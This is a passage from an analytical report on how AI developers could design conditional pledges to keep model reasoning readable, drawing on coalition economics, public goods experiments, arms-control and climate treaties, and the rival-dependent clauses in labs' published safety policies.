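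The third option is to name the companies or countries that must sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty, treats both the United States and China as essential to any viable agreement. A named list makes sense when an agreement would be pointless without particular members. But it gives each of them a veto, and it goes out of date when companies merge or new rivals appear.

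Drafters can also combine these rules, as in the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which required both a minimum number of countries and a minimum share of emissions. An AI pledge among five developers could require two named leaders and any two of the other three. Only a company whose absence would make the pledge worthless could then block it alone.

### Why stable coalitions may be small

Economists have studied thresholds mostly in environmental treaties, where no world government can force a country to join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded that agreements without outside enforcement can do little when many countries share a resource.

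In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) explains the difficulty with a simple model. Countries first decide whether to join an agreement, and the members then choose the pollution cuts that give them the largest combined gain. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each unit a country cuts is worth 1 to every other country, and that its cuts cost it half the square of the total amount it cuts. Each member cuts more when there are more members, because it takes into account the benefit to all the others.

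With four members, each country cuts 3 units at a cost of 4.5. If one leaves, the other three each cut only 2 units, so the departing country loses 3 in benefits but saves 4.5 in costs, and it is better off leaving. With three members, each cuts 2 units at a cost of 2. A country that leaves loses 2 and saves 2, so it has no reason to leave. Coalitions of more than three members are always unstable in this model, whatever the size of the costs or benefits.

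The result depends heavily on what happens after a country leaves. Here the remaining members carry on with a slightly weaker agreement. If a minimum participation clause ended the agreement instead, a country leaving the group of four would lose all 9 units that the others were cutting, so it would stay.

The clause works only if the remaining members would let the agreement end. Three countries that carried on without the fourth would still gain 2 each, so they would be tempted to waive the clause and sign a new agreement among themselves. The five developers face the same temptation, so a strict threshold needs a credible promise not to offer an easier one later. If one developer refuses to sign a pledge with a threshold of five, the other four could draw up a new one and get 3 each, while the holdout gets 8. A second developer could then refuse in the hope that the last three would carry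 on without it. Those three would carry on because they would still get 1 each, but two developers alone would lose money. The pledge would therefore shrink to no fewer than three signatories, or four if the developers compete for customers.

Countries also have reasons to choose a threshold below full membership. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, model negotiations in which countries first set the minimum number of signatories and then decide whether to sign. The countries settle on a minimum that supports a partial coalition, and even those that do not intend to sign may agree to it. The five-developer example suggests why, since a developer that is sure to be the outsider gets 8 under a threshold of four and only 5 under a threshold of five. That developer has a reason to help draft the pledge, so its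 presence at the negotiations is poor evidence that it plans to join.

Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015) reach a similar conclusion for countries that differ from one another. Requiring everyone to participate would be efficient, but a country with enough bargaining power can secure a rule that lets it stay out. An AI company in an especially strong position could likewise argue that a threshold that can be met without its signature is more realistic.

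Barrett later found, in *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), that the size of the largest stable group depends on the problem rather than always being three. For some problems even 200 countries can cooperate, but cooperation on that scale lasts only when the gains are small. The five-developer example shows the same pattern if each adoption is worth 1.1 to everyone instead of 2. Four adopters would then each lose 0.6, while five would each gain 0.5. Nobody could free ride, because the rule would be worthwhile only if all five adopted it, but they would gain very little.

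Harstad acknowledges that real treaties are often much larger than these models predict, and he describes several ways to enlarge a coalition. Members can penalize outsiders, pay reluctant countries to join, or ask less of everyone, since a modest agreement can attract more members. They can also sign short agreements until an important country joins, and then a long one. Short agreements discourage investment in cleaner technology, because a country that invests can expect its partners to demand deeper cuts from it at the next negotiation. The prospect of losing this investment gives the missing country a reason to join. AI developers might copy this approach by renewing a pledge every year until a major rival signed, although yearly renewal would give them less reason to invest in making readable models cheaper.

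### Fast followers and open-weight models

A fast follower is a developer that can reproduce the leaders' abilities soon after they appear. If it stays outside the pledge, it can take customers from the signers and build the unreadable systems the pledge was meant to prevent.

The signers may be able to tolerate some lost business. If all five leading developers signed and each new follower took business worth 1 from every signer, each signer would gain 5 with no followers, 4 with one and nothing with five. How soon followers could take that business depends partly on how far behind they are. If the rule slows the signers to three quarters of a follower's speed, a follower that is six months behind will catch up in two years, and one that is three months behind will catch up in one. These times assume that the follower makes its own progress. A company that mostly copies the leaders will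 slow down when they do, while one that adopts a much more efficient unreadable design could catch up sooner.

A lag in test scores is therefore only a starting point for deciding who must sign. The drafters also need to know whether the lagging company could serve the same customers, whether it has enough chips to do so, and how much it depends on copying. They can safely leave out a company that could not threaten the signers while the pledge is in force.

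The danger from the follower's own models may be a stronger reason to include it. The example assumes that each adoption makes everyone a little safer, so four adopters achieve most of what five could. But if one unreadable system could cause a disaster on its own, four adopters might achieve almost nothing, and developers would get the benefit of 10 only if all five adopted the rule. The threshold would have to be five, but a developer would not be tempted to free ride, since by refusing it would lose the benefit too. It would need only the assurance that everyone else would sign.

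The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, believes that a single reckless project outside an agreement could cancel out the caution of every member. It also expects companies to lobby their governments against joining if outsiders could undercut them.

Its solution is to control outsiders' access to AI chips and markets. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could therefore deny outsiders new chips and give members access to shared computing power. It could also ban imports of AI services from countries that refused to join.

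In the five-developer example with competition for customers, a developer is better off by 7 outside the pledge than inside it, whatever the others do. A ban that stopped outsiders from taking the signers' customers would reduce this advantage to 3. If signers also received shared computing power worth more than 3 to each, every developer would want to join, and the threshold would no longer matter much. Tabarrok reaches the same conclusion for any public good whose benefits the organizer can reserve for those who sign.

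But governments would have to impose most of these measures, and the plan can't put much pressure on anyone else until the United States and China agree to it. The MIRI team also concedes that better algorithms could gradually reduce the number of chips an outsider needs, although it thinks they would take many years to erase the coalition's advantage. Some of the team's harsher proposals, such as sabotaging forbidden projects, would be hard to justify for a rule about readable reasoning.

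Open-weight developers pose a further difficulty because they publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. A signatory can promise that its future models will reason in readable text, but it can't recall the models it has already released or easily stop others from retraining a readable model to hide its reasoning. A single release could also help many followers, including companies too small for the drafters to have noticed. An open-weight developer near the frontier therefore belongs on the list even if it has few customers, and its commitment would have to cover what it publishes as well as what it trains.

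A list of required signers can't include every future rival, so the signers might agree to review the pledge if an outsider releases a comparable model without the restriction. Ending the pledge automatically in that case would protect them better from lost business, but then any outsider able to build such a model could end the pledge by releasing it.

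## What have experiments with conditional pledges found?

In theory, a conditional promise protects anyone who signs it, but everyone may still refuse. Economists have studied what people do by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play a public goods game. Each player gets some points to keep or put into a common project, which pays out to everyone in the group, including those who put in nothing. As in the five-developer example, contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off.

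When participants can't make promises, they typically start by contributing around half of what would be best for the group, and contribute less in later rounds. Selfishness explains only part of this decline. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) cites an analysis of 18 earlier studies in which 62 percent of contributors were conditional cooperators, who give if others give and stop when they see others holding back. A conditional pledge ought to suit such people.

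### Letting each person name a condition

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested conditional pledges with 195 participants at Heidelberg University, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. In each round, everyone had 10 points and could keep or contribute all of them. Each contribution gave 6 points to every member, including the contributor, so the contributor lost 4 points while the group gained 20.

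In 19 of the groups, participants decided whether to contribute. In the other 20, they could also promise to contribute only if at least a certain number of others did. Each person chose their own threshold, so nobody had to set one for the whole group. A computer then found the largest set of contributors that satisfied everyone's conditions. If three people each required two others, one required four and one refused, only the first three contributed.

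Over the last ten rounds, participants who could set conditions contributed 93 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those who could not. In a second version, each participant had a one in five chance of gaining nothing from the project, and nobody knew which of the others would gain nothing. Among those who stood to gain, the figures were 81 and 53 percent.

The payoffs suggest how a group can build up to full cooperation. If three members each contribute on condition that two others do, they get 18 points each and the two outsiders get 28. An outsider can switch from "never" to "only if all four others do" at no risk, because nothing changes unless the other outsider also switches, in which case everyone gets 30. But a group with four contributors may stay at four, since the last outsider gets 34 and would lose 4 by joining. In the version where everyone gained from the project,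 every group with conditional promises had four or five contributors in each of the last four rounds.

However, participants needed practice with the promises, which did no better than simple choices in the early rounds. In the version with hidden differences, contributions also fell sharply at the end, partly because some participants tried to free ride on a group that was working well. When they withdrew, the others' conditions were no longer met, and cooperation collapsed.

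In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) proved that if people improve their promises without taking risks, a group can settle only on an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the 2015 experiment, only about half of the promises were cautious in this sense. The theory predicted the groups' final outcomes better than it predicted how they reached them.

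An AI developer could also accept part of a restriction, such as giving up a small amount of performance but not a large one. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022) tested promises of the form "I will contribute x units if the total reaches y". When participants knew one another's payoffs, almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient in the same sense. Conditional promises can therefore work when people choose how much to give as well as whether to.

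### Refunds, bonuses and deadlines

Crowdfunding comes closer to an assurance contract, because the organizer sets one threshold for everyone. Cason and colleagues recruited 280 students at Purdue University and put them in groups of ten. A project cost 300 experimental dollars, and each participant privately learned what it was worth to them, between 20 and 100. They had two minutes to contribute as often as they liked. They could see everyone's contributions but could not withdraw their own. If the total fell short of 300, everyone got their money back.

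Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, so all were worth funding. The experimenters varied what contributors received on top of their refund if a campaign failed.

| Bonus if the campaign fails | Campaigns that succeeded | Average shortfall when they failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of all contributions | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of contributions made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

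With a refund alone, more than half of these worthwhile projects failed. Unlike Bagnoli and Lipman's neighbours, the participants did not know what the project was worth to everyone else. Many seem to have read a slow start as a sign that others were free riding. When early contributions were low, people were less likely to contribute later. In failed campaigns, 22 percent of participants gave nothing.

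Each bonus raised the success rate, and the difference between the two could have been due to chance. When the bonus applied throughout, many people waited until the last few seconds to contribute. At least 73 of the 220 campaigns on these terms failed after reaching a point where a single contributor could have decided the result. When only early contributions earned the bonus, the average total halfway through was 234, compared with 165, and the organizer paid out less for failed campaigns.

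A 10 percent bonus was less effective than a 20 percent bonus, so a foundation that wanted to support an AI pledge should probably not count on the token payment that is enough in Tabarrok's simplest model. It could copy the early deadline, perhaps by paying only developers that sign in the first month. The offer itself might also help. In *Signaling Quality* (2024), the same three economists argue that sponsors of strong projects are more willing to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them, so contributors can take an offer as evidence that a project is strong.

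### When some people stay out

Unlike the crowdfunding participants, those in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) could vote on whether to go ahead after learning how many people were willing to commit. At the University of Amsterdam, 164 people played 20 rounds in groups of four, with 20 points each per round. In the main version, participants first said whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute all their points. The volunteers then learned how many of them there were and voted. The pledge took effect only if every volunteer agreed, and it left the others free to contribute or not.

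Groups that could form a pledge contributed more than groups that could not. When each point contributed to the project gave every member 0.4 points, the averages were 10.6 points per person with a pledge option and 5.0 without one. When each point gave every member 0.65 points, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

But volunteers were very reluctant to let anyone free ride. With the lower return, a pledge by three volunteers would have left each of them with about 23 points and the outsider with 44, while all four would have had 20 if nobody contributed. The three volunteers rejected the pledge 77 percent of the time. When all four volunteered, which gave each of them 31.5 points, they went ahead 69 percent of the time, and 94 percent of the time in the last five rounds. Volunteers gave up less by refusing than these point totals suggest, because people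 contributed a little even without a pledge. Still, Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals mainly to a dislike of unfairness.

That dislike could make a strict threshold more credible, because four developers who would rather have no pledge than one that enriches a holdout have reason to carry out their threat to walk away. This seems to have worked in the small groups in Amsterdam, where pledges covering all four members became more common over time.

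Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, found that conditional pledging did not work in larger groups. They ran a similar game with 308 students in groups of four, eight or twelve, and adjusted the payoffs so that a pledge covering the same share of a group was equally profitable at every size.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
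|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed pledges that everyone volunteered for | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Groups with at least one person who always voted against a nearly complete pledge | 42% | 77% | 90% |
| Proposed pledges that took effect | 41% | 15% | 11% |

People in large groups were no more hostile to free riders than people in small ones. At every group size, about a fifth of participants always voted against pledges that covered at least three quarters of the group but not all of it, though they nearly always accepted complete ones. Every volunteer had a veto, so a single objector could stop a pledge, and larger groups were more likely to contain one. Vetoing a pledge rarely persuaded the holdouts to join. After a nearly complete pledge failed, most volunteers offered to sign again in the next round, but in larger groups the holdouts were less likely to change their minds.

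The veto caused much of the harm here, so drafters should hesitate to give signatories a second vote once the final list is known. They could instead set the threshold in advance and make signatures binding once the pledge reaches it. But someone who would have voted against a partial pledge because they object to free riders might also refuse to sign one with a threshold below full membership.

A failed pledge can also do harm. In Amsterdam, when the project paid the higher return and a pledge fell through, participants contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that had never had the option to pledge. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, and there was no clear difference at the lower return. Still, developers that already keep their models' reasoning readable might become less inclined to do so after a pledge fails.

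Getting people to adopt an arrangement seems harder than making it work. Dannenberg and Gallier's review of 20 years of experiments, *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (2019), found that almost all such arrangements improve cooperation once in place, but that groups do not always choose them.

### Negotiating one rule for everybody

What the parties negotiate about also matters. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared three ways to bargain over a public good: negotiating individual commitments, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change; a complicated common commitment, as in the Kyoto Protocol; or one minimum that applied to everyone. According to *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, which summarizes the design, four participants in unequal positions bargained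 over a computer network for real money, and the result was a binding contract. The instructions never mentioned climate change.

Negotiating a single minimum produced substantially more cooperation than either of the other methods. A likely reason is that any proposal to raise the minimum includes the condition that everyone else does more too, whereas a negotiator who offers a larger individual commitment gets nothing certain in return. For AI developers, this favours one rule worded identically for every company over promises that each company writes for itself. Because the four participants were unequal, the result also suggests that a uniform rule can work even when its signatories differ.

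### From students to AI developers

Participants in these experiments earned an average of about €12 in Heidelberg, €24 in Amsterdam and $26 at Purdue, whereas an AI developer could gain or lose billions. Large stakes give a company more reason to study a pledge carefully but also more temptation to break it, and none of these experiments can show which effect would be stronger.

Enforcement is a clearer weakness of these experiments. In the main experiments, participants could not break a binding pledge because the computer carried it out. Kosfeld and colleagues also ran a version with another 52 people in which members could hold back their points but faced a penalty that removed any gain from doing so. Groups took longer to learn, but the results were otherwise similar. Automatic compliance may therefore not be essential, provided that punishment is certain. But the computer detected every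 breach immediately, while a developer could train an unreadable model for months before anyone noticed. Because participants could be sure that the others would comply, the high contribution rates are weak evidence of what people do when they have to trust a rival's word.

Outsiders were also less threatening in the laboratory because they took nothing from the contributors, whereas an AI company outside a pledge could take its rivals' customers. Volunteers often rejected partial pledges that were profitable, and developers may be even less willing to accept them.

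Participants in the crowdfunding experiment also knew what their contributions would fund. A project needed exactly 300 experimental dollars, so they could see when their own contribution might decide the result. AI developers disagree about how dangerous unreadable reasoning is, and nobody knows how many of them would have to abstain from using it to prevent a disaster. A company that can't tell whether its own restraint would make the difference has less reason to offer it. A pledge's threshold can make each signature decisive for whether the pledge takes effect, but companies would still be uncertain about the underlying danger.

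Another problem is that developers might get only one serious attempt. In Heidelberg, conditional promises gained their advantage after participants had played several rounds with the same people and seen all their earlier conditions. But developers could exchange drafts for months and learn each other's conditions before anyone was bound, while the Heidelberg students could not talk to one another. Exchanging drafts might make up for some of the missing rounds.

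The small number of leading developers could also help, since a pledge among four or five companies would resemble the small groups in which pledges took effect most often. If drafters add fast followers and open-weight developers to make the pledge more effective, there may be eight or twelve parties, and giving each one a veto would be much riskier.

It is less clear whether companies would share the students' dislike of free riders. Managers who answer to shareholders might accept a profitable partial pledge that an indignant student would reject. This would make agreement easier, but it would also weaken the threat that pushes holdouts to join. Governments, at least, do seem to care who else has joined. Kosfeld and colleagues note that in 2006 an official Dutch advisory council recommended against following the Kyoto criteria too strictly, partly because large countries such as the United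 States had not ratified the agreement.

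## What happened to treaties and laws that waited for others to join?

Governments have made several large commitments that depended on others joining, but unlike volunteers in a laboratory, they cannot rely on a computer to carry out their pledges. The table covers five of these commitments, as well as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991, in which the United States acted first and invited the Soviet Union to follow.

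| Case | Trigger | Who was decisive | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by 44 named states | Each of the 44, nine of which are missing | Not in force, but tests have become rare |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 countries, including developed countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Russia, once the United States had left in 2001 | In force since February 2005, with no targets after 2020 |
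| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 countries with 55% of global emissions | China and the United States, then the European Union | In force since November 2016 |
| EU offer of a 30% emissions cut (2007) | "Comparable" cuts by other developed countries and adequate contributions from richer developing ones | The EU, as judge of its own condition | Lapsed in 2020 without taking effect |
| National Popular Vote Interstate Compact (first member in 2007) | US states with 270 of the 538 electoral votes | Swing states, especially Pennsylvania and Michigan | 222 votes, so not in effect |
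| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (1991) | None | The United States, which moved first | Largely carried out, but never verified |

### Names or numbers

The test ban treaty commits each member not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", according to the text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). The obstacle is that 44 listed states must all ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The negotiators, who met at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, listed the members that had taken part in the 1996 talks and had nuclear power or research reactors.

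In *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations, Johnson (2009) explains that everyone knew the real targets were eight states: the five recognized nuclear powers, plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Naming only those eight would have seemed to accept the last three as nuclear powers, which many governments opposed. A longer list avoided that problem but also gave dozens of other countries a veto.

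The negotiators proposed several alternatives. Japan would have accepted any 30 ratifications, while Sweden proposed 40, including the five nuclear powers. The United States suggested that if the treaty was not in force after two years, the countries that had ratified it could meet and waive the missing ratifications, provided all five nuclear powers had ratified. Austria wanted countries that had ratified to be able to apply the treaty provisionally among themselves. But Britain, Russia and China insisted on binding India, Israel and Pakistan. Britain's ambassador argued that a simple count would not guarantee that any important country joined. He also expected a strict list to reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India embarrassingly alone outside the treaty.

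The plan failed. India had its own condition, a timetable for eliminating all nuclear weapons, and it regarded the list as coercion. When a draft in May 1996 made the treaty depend on the countries hosting its monitoring stations, India withdrew its stations. Pakistan voted for the finished treaty but would not sign it before India did. George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia, had warned in June that it was self-defeating to require a signature that was unlikely to come.

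The strict list may not have been necessary. A former US official told Johnson about a Russian memo proposing that the five nuclear powers sign the treaty themselves if the talks stalled, then open it to others. If this recollection is right, Russia could have accepted a much shorter list, and the chairman of the talks conceded to a demand that was only a bargaining position.

Other arms treaties set lower thresholds for taking effect. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed three named countries and any 40 others, and it took effect in less than two years. China and France didn't join until 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed any 65 countries. Because it could take effect without the United States, the Clinton administration could tell a reluctant Senate that America would lose posts and influence by staying out, and the Senate approved it in April 1997. A country named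 as a required member doesn't face this pressure, because the treaty can't take effect without it.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Letting an AI pledge take effect once a set number of parties join therefore suits a pledge that would be worth having even without a particular rival. That rival then has a reason to join quickly, rather than bargain over a signature the pledge can't take effect without.

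### The last signatures cost the most

The popular-vote compact, which would give its members' electoral votes to the national winner, takes effect based on a count of electoral votes, but after 19 years that condition has come to resemble a list of particular states that must join. The campaign page *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes* (National Popular Vote) gives the current total as 222, from 18 states and the District of Columbia. Virginia joined in April 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*).

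The remaining 48 electoral votes could come from five swing states that Democrats will fully control after the November 2026 elections, according to NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026). Together they have 61 votes: 19 in Pennsylvania, 15 in Michigan, 11 in Arizona, 10 in Wisconsin and 6 in Nevada. If no other state joins, the compact needs both Pennsylvania and Michigan, plus any two of the other three. Pennsylvania and Michigan would each have an effective veto, which isn't written into the compact but arose because most of the willing states had already joined.

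The states joined in this order partly because some had much more to lose than others. A state that reliably votes for one party gives up little by joining, since presidential candidates mostly ignore it already, while a swing state gives up a great deal of their attention. Nevada's legislature passed the compact in 2019, but the governor, a Democrat, vetoed it because he thought the state would lose influence (Daily Kos, *Nevada takes first key step toward joining pact to elect president*).

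Signing also has greater consequences as the total approaches 270 electoral votes. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, used to support the compact, but NPR found that she had not commented recently on whether her state should join. The governors or incoming governors of Pennsylvania and Nevada say they are open to signing, so the compact could still succeed. But politicians' support when their signatures could not yet change anything was weak evidence of what they would do once their signatures could bring the compact into force. An AI developer that signs while the threshold is far away may similarly be counting on never having to comply.

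The compact also sensibly prevents its members from waiting to see which candidate the compact will help before deciding whether to honour it. Members must hold 270 electoral votes on July 20 of an election year for it to govern that election, and a state that withdraws after that date remains bound until the next president takes office. Legal doubts remain, since the US Constitution requires Congress to consent to agreements between states, and scholars disagree about whether this one needs consent.

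The Kyoto Protocol also gave Russia an unwritten veto after President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. The United States produced about 36 percent of the emissions that counted towards the threshold, and Russia about 17 percent. The other developed countries together accounted for about 64 percent with Russia but only 47 percent without it, which was too little for the protocol to take effect.

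Russia's own target was easy to meet. The protocol allowed it to emit as much as in 1990, and its emissions had fallen by about a third since then as its economy shrank. It nevertheless waited until November 2004 to ratify, and in the meantime won more generous credits for its forests and the EU's backing for its entry into the World Trade Organization. It did have one legitimate reason to hesitate, because the United States, the most likely big buyer of its spare emission permits, had withdrawn. But a party that would give up almost nothing can still demand large concessions if everyone else needs its signature.

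The Paris Agreement met a similar double threshold in less than ten months, compared with nearly seven years for Kyoto. China and the United States, which together produced about 38 percent of global emissions, joined on the same day in September 2016. The EU's ratification a month later put the agreement over the threshold. Its modest obligations were one reason for the speed, but governments were also hurrying to finish before the American presidential election.

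Light obligations helped the Paris Agreement take effect quickly, and they helped a great deal. Each country sets its own emissions target and must report on it, but is not legally required to meet it. President Obama could therefore join without asking the Senate, which had rejected the nuclear test ban treaty. AI developers could probably agree just as quickly on a pledge that let each company decide how readable its models should be, but they would know much less about what their rivals had promised than if the pledge set one standard for everyone.

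The thresholds in the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements applied only to taking effect, so neither agreement protects its members from later departures. Canada left Kyoto, and the United States left Paris in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, but both agreements stayed in force for everyone else.

### Who decides what is "comparable"?

In March 2007, the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2007) committed the EU to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. The EU would raise the cut to 30 percent if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately". In Agence Europe's *Spring summit may choose to make targets on renewables binding*, the EU's environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, said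 the unconditional cut was meant to persuade the United States and others by example.

The unconditional part also weakened the offer. Other countries could expect two thirds of the cut even if they did nothing, so meeting the EU's condition would gain them only the remaining ten percentage points.

The EU also did not specify how to measure "comparable". Before the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17 percent from their 2005 level. The EU's offer was equivalent to a cut of about 14 percent from 2005, but measured from 1990, the EU was offering 20 percent and the United States only about 4. Each side could therefore choose a baseline that made its own offer look larger. According to a December 2008 text published by the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2008), the EU also asked for "a comparable level of effort". Effort is different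 from the size of the cut, since a country that depends heavily on coal might make a large effort and achieve a small cut.

Other governments also made conditional offers. Japan promised to cut emissions by 25 percent if all the major economies joined an ambitious agreement. Australia promised a 5 percent cut regardless and up to 25 percent as part of a strong global deal. Each government judged whether its own condition had been met, and none had much reason to be the first to say it had. The conditional offers, which took the form "I restrict if you restrict", depended on one another and lapsed without taking effect.

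By 2019, EU emissions were about a quarter below their 1990 level, and in 2020, during the pandemic, they were about 30 percent below it. The EU had roughly achieved its conditional cut without the condition being met. Recession and cheaper renewable energy explain some of this, and nobody could have predicted the pandemic. Still, the cut the EU was bargaining with may have been less expensive than it feared.

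A pledge by AI developers to match "comparable safeguards" would lead to the same argument. The developers could avoid some of it by agreeing in advance on a measure, a date and an outside party to decide.

### Moving first

In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. By contrast, the two countries had spent nine years negotiating START, the treaty on long-range weapons they signed that July.

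Bush had little to lose because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and most of the American short-range weapons in Europe no longer had a purpose. He was more worried that a disintegrating Soviet Union would lose control of its own weapons. Gorbachev also wanted cuts, so the case is weak evidence that a rival will follow when it is strongly tempted not to.

Moving this quickly meant that the initiatives had no legal force and no inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised, but they could not prove it. Russia still has a large stock of short-range nuclear weapons.

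China later considered moving first on the test ban and decided against it. In *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force*, Johnson (2018) describes learning on a visit to Beijing in October 2012 that the government had thought about ratifying before the United States to encourage the Senate. It concluded that the Americans would accept the concession without reciprocating, and that Russia had already lost leverage by ratifying in 2000. Much of the value of ratifying, for China, lay in what it might get in return, unlike Bush's first move, which was worth making even if Gorbachev ignored it.

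### How an unfinished treaty can still restrain

Gorbachev's reply to Bush included a one-year pause in nuclear testing. France and the United States began their own pauses in 1992, so three of the five recognized nuclear powers had stopped testing before the treaty talks began in 1994. The treaty therefore doesn't account for all of the decline in testing, and Johnson overstates its effect by claiming that every nuclear-armed state would still be testing without it.

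The nuclear test ban treaty seems to have made the pauses in testing last. China went on testing during the negotiations, and France broke its pause for six final tests, but both signed on the first day. Johnson, whose paper covers the period to 2013, found that no country had tested after signing. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea. That count appears to treat India's 1998 explosions as one test and Pakistan's as another, while Johnson counts five or six for each country.

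The CTBT has had some influence without entering into force, partly because its supporters set up the monitoring network provisionally instead of waiting for the missing states. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) judges that the network works better than the negotiators expected. Countries that have signed a treaty also have a duty not to undermine its purpose while they wait for it to take effect. And the established nuclear powers already had data from hundreds of tests, so they gave up less by not testing than a newcomer would have.

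The popular-vote compact has not changed how any member casts its electoral votes. A state that followed the national result on its own would give up control of its votes without changing the system. But most nuclear powers seem content not to test as long as their rivals don't either, as in the assurance game, so a test-ban treaty can reassure them even before it takes effect. An AI pledge that had not yet reached its threshold might also reassure developers that fear unreadable models.

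This kind of restraint can break down because it remains conditional. When Johnson spoke to officials and experts in 2012 and 2013, China was waiting for the United States to ratify, India was waiting for both of them, and Pakistan was officially waiting for India. The Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, which left all three waiting. In 2023, Russia withdrew its ratification to "mirror" the American position, although the Arms Control Association notes that Russia, as a signatory, is still bound not to act against the treaty's purpose.

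Late in 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests and said he had ordered American testing "on an equal basis". A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would resume only if the United States did so first. Both positions are conditional, but their triggers differ in how easily they can be detected. The monitoring network would almost certainly detect a full-scale American test, but it might miss explosions as small as those the United States alleges. The United States says China carried out one such explosion in June 2020, but the available seismic data are inconclusive.

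Inspectors have no right to visit the site because the treaty is not in force. By requiring complete membership before it takes effect, the treaty has left existing members without a tool they need to settle accusations that could end the moratorium. Drafters of an AI pledge could avoid this by starting disclosure and inspections among the first signatories, even if the restriction had to wait for more to join.

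Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the monitoring network, wants the United States, Russia and China to ratify together. Some of the people Johnson met in India suggested the same for India and Pakistan. France and Britain coordinated their ratifications in 1998. A joint ratification would spare each country from going first, but the American president would still need the support of two thirds of the Senate.

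## Which AI developers tie their own safety rules to what rivals do?

At least three leading AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google DeepMind) have published safety policies that depend partly on what their competitors do. Most of the commitments in these policies take effect when a model reaches a certain level of capability, and the clauses about rivals modify those commitments. The companies needed no outside agreement to adopt these clauses, and each can amend its own policy.

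The table lists the main clauses and an older promise in OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. In every case, the company that made the promise also judges whether the condition holds.

| Clause | Trigger | What changes | What the company must disclose | Must it tighten again if rivals do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless "bad actor", such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe | It may loosen its restrictions substantially | Its reasons, as far as possible | No |
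| Anthropic, 2025 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its required safeguards | The overall risk from AI systems, including its own | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its requirements but must stay more protective | That it is making an adjustment | Only as far as it must to stay more protective |
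| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | It may not adopt some of its own | Nothing specific | Not explicitly |
| Anthropic, 2026, when it leads | No rival will soon have a model as capable as its best | It delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Its assessment of the risks, every three to six months | Only if it still has a lead |
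| Anthropic, 2026, when rivals are careful | All rivals with such models can argue strongly that the risk is contained | It delays until it matches or exceeds their safety | The same | Yes |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A careful project comes close to artificial general intelligence first | It stops competing and starts helping | Nothing specific | Not applicable |

### How Anthropic's exception widened

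Anthropic (2023) made its first promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and matched each level with safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it became able to build stronger models before it could protect them, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards were ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

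Under a footnote, Anthropic could move a model to a lower level if society's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were just as dangerous. The only exception was the extreme emergency in the first row of the table, and only where AI would itself help in the defence. Anthropic said it would consult governments before using this exception.

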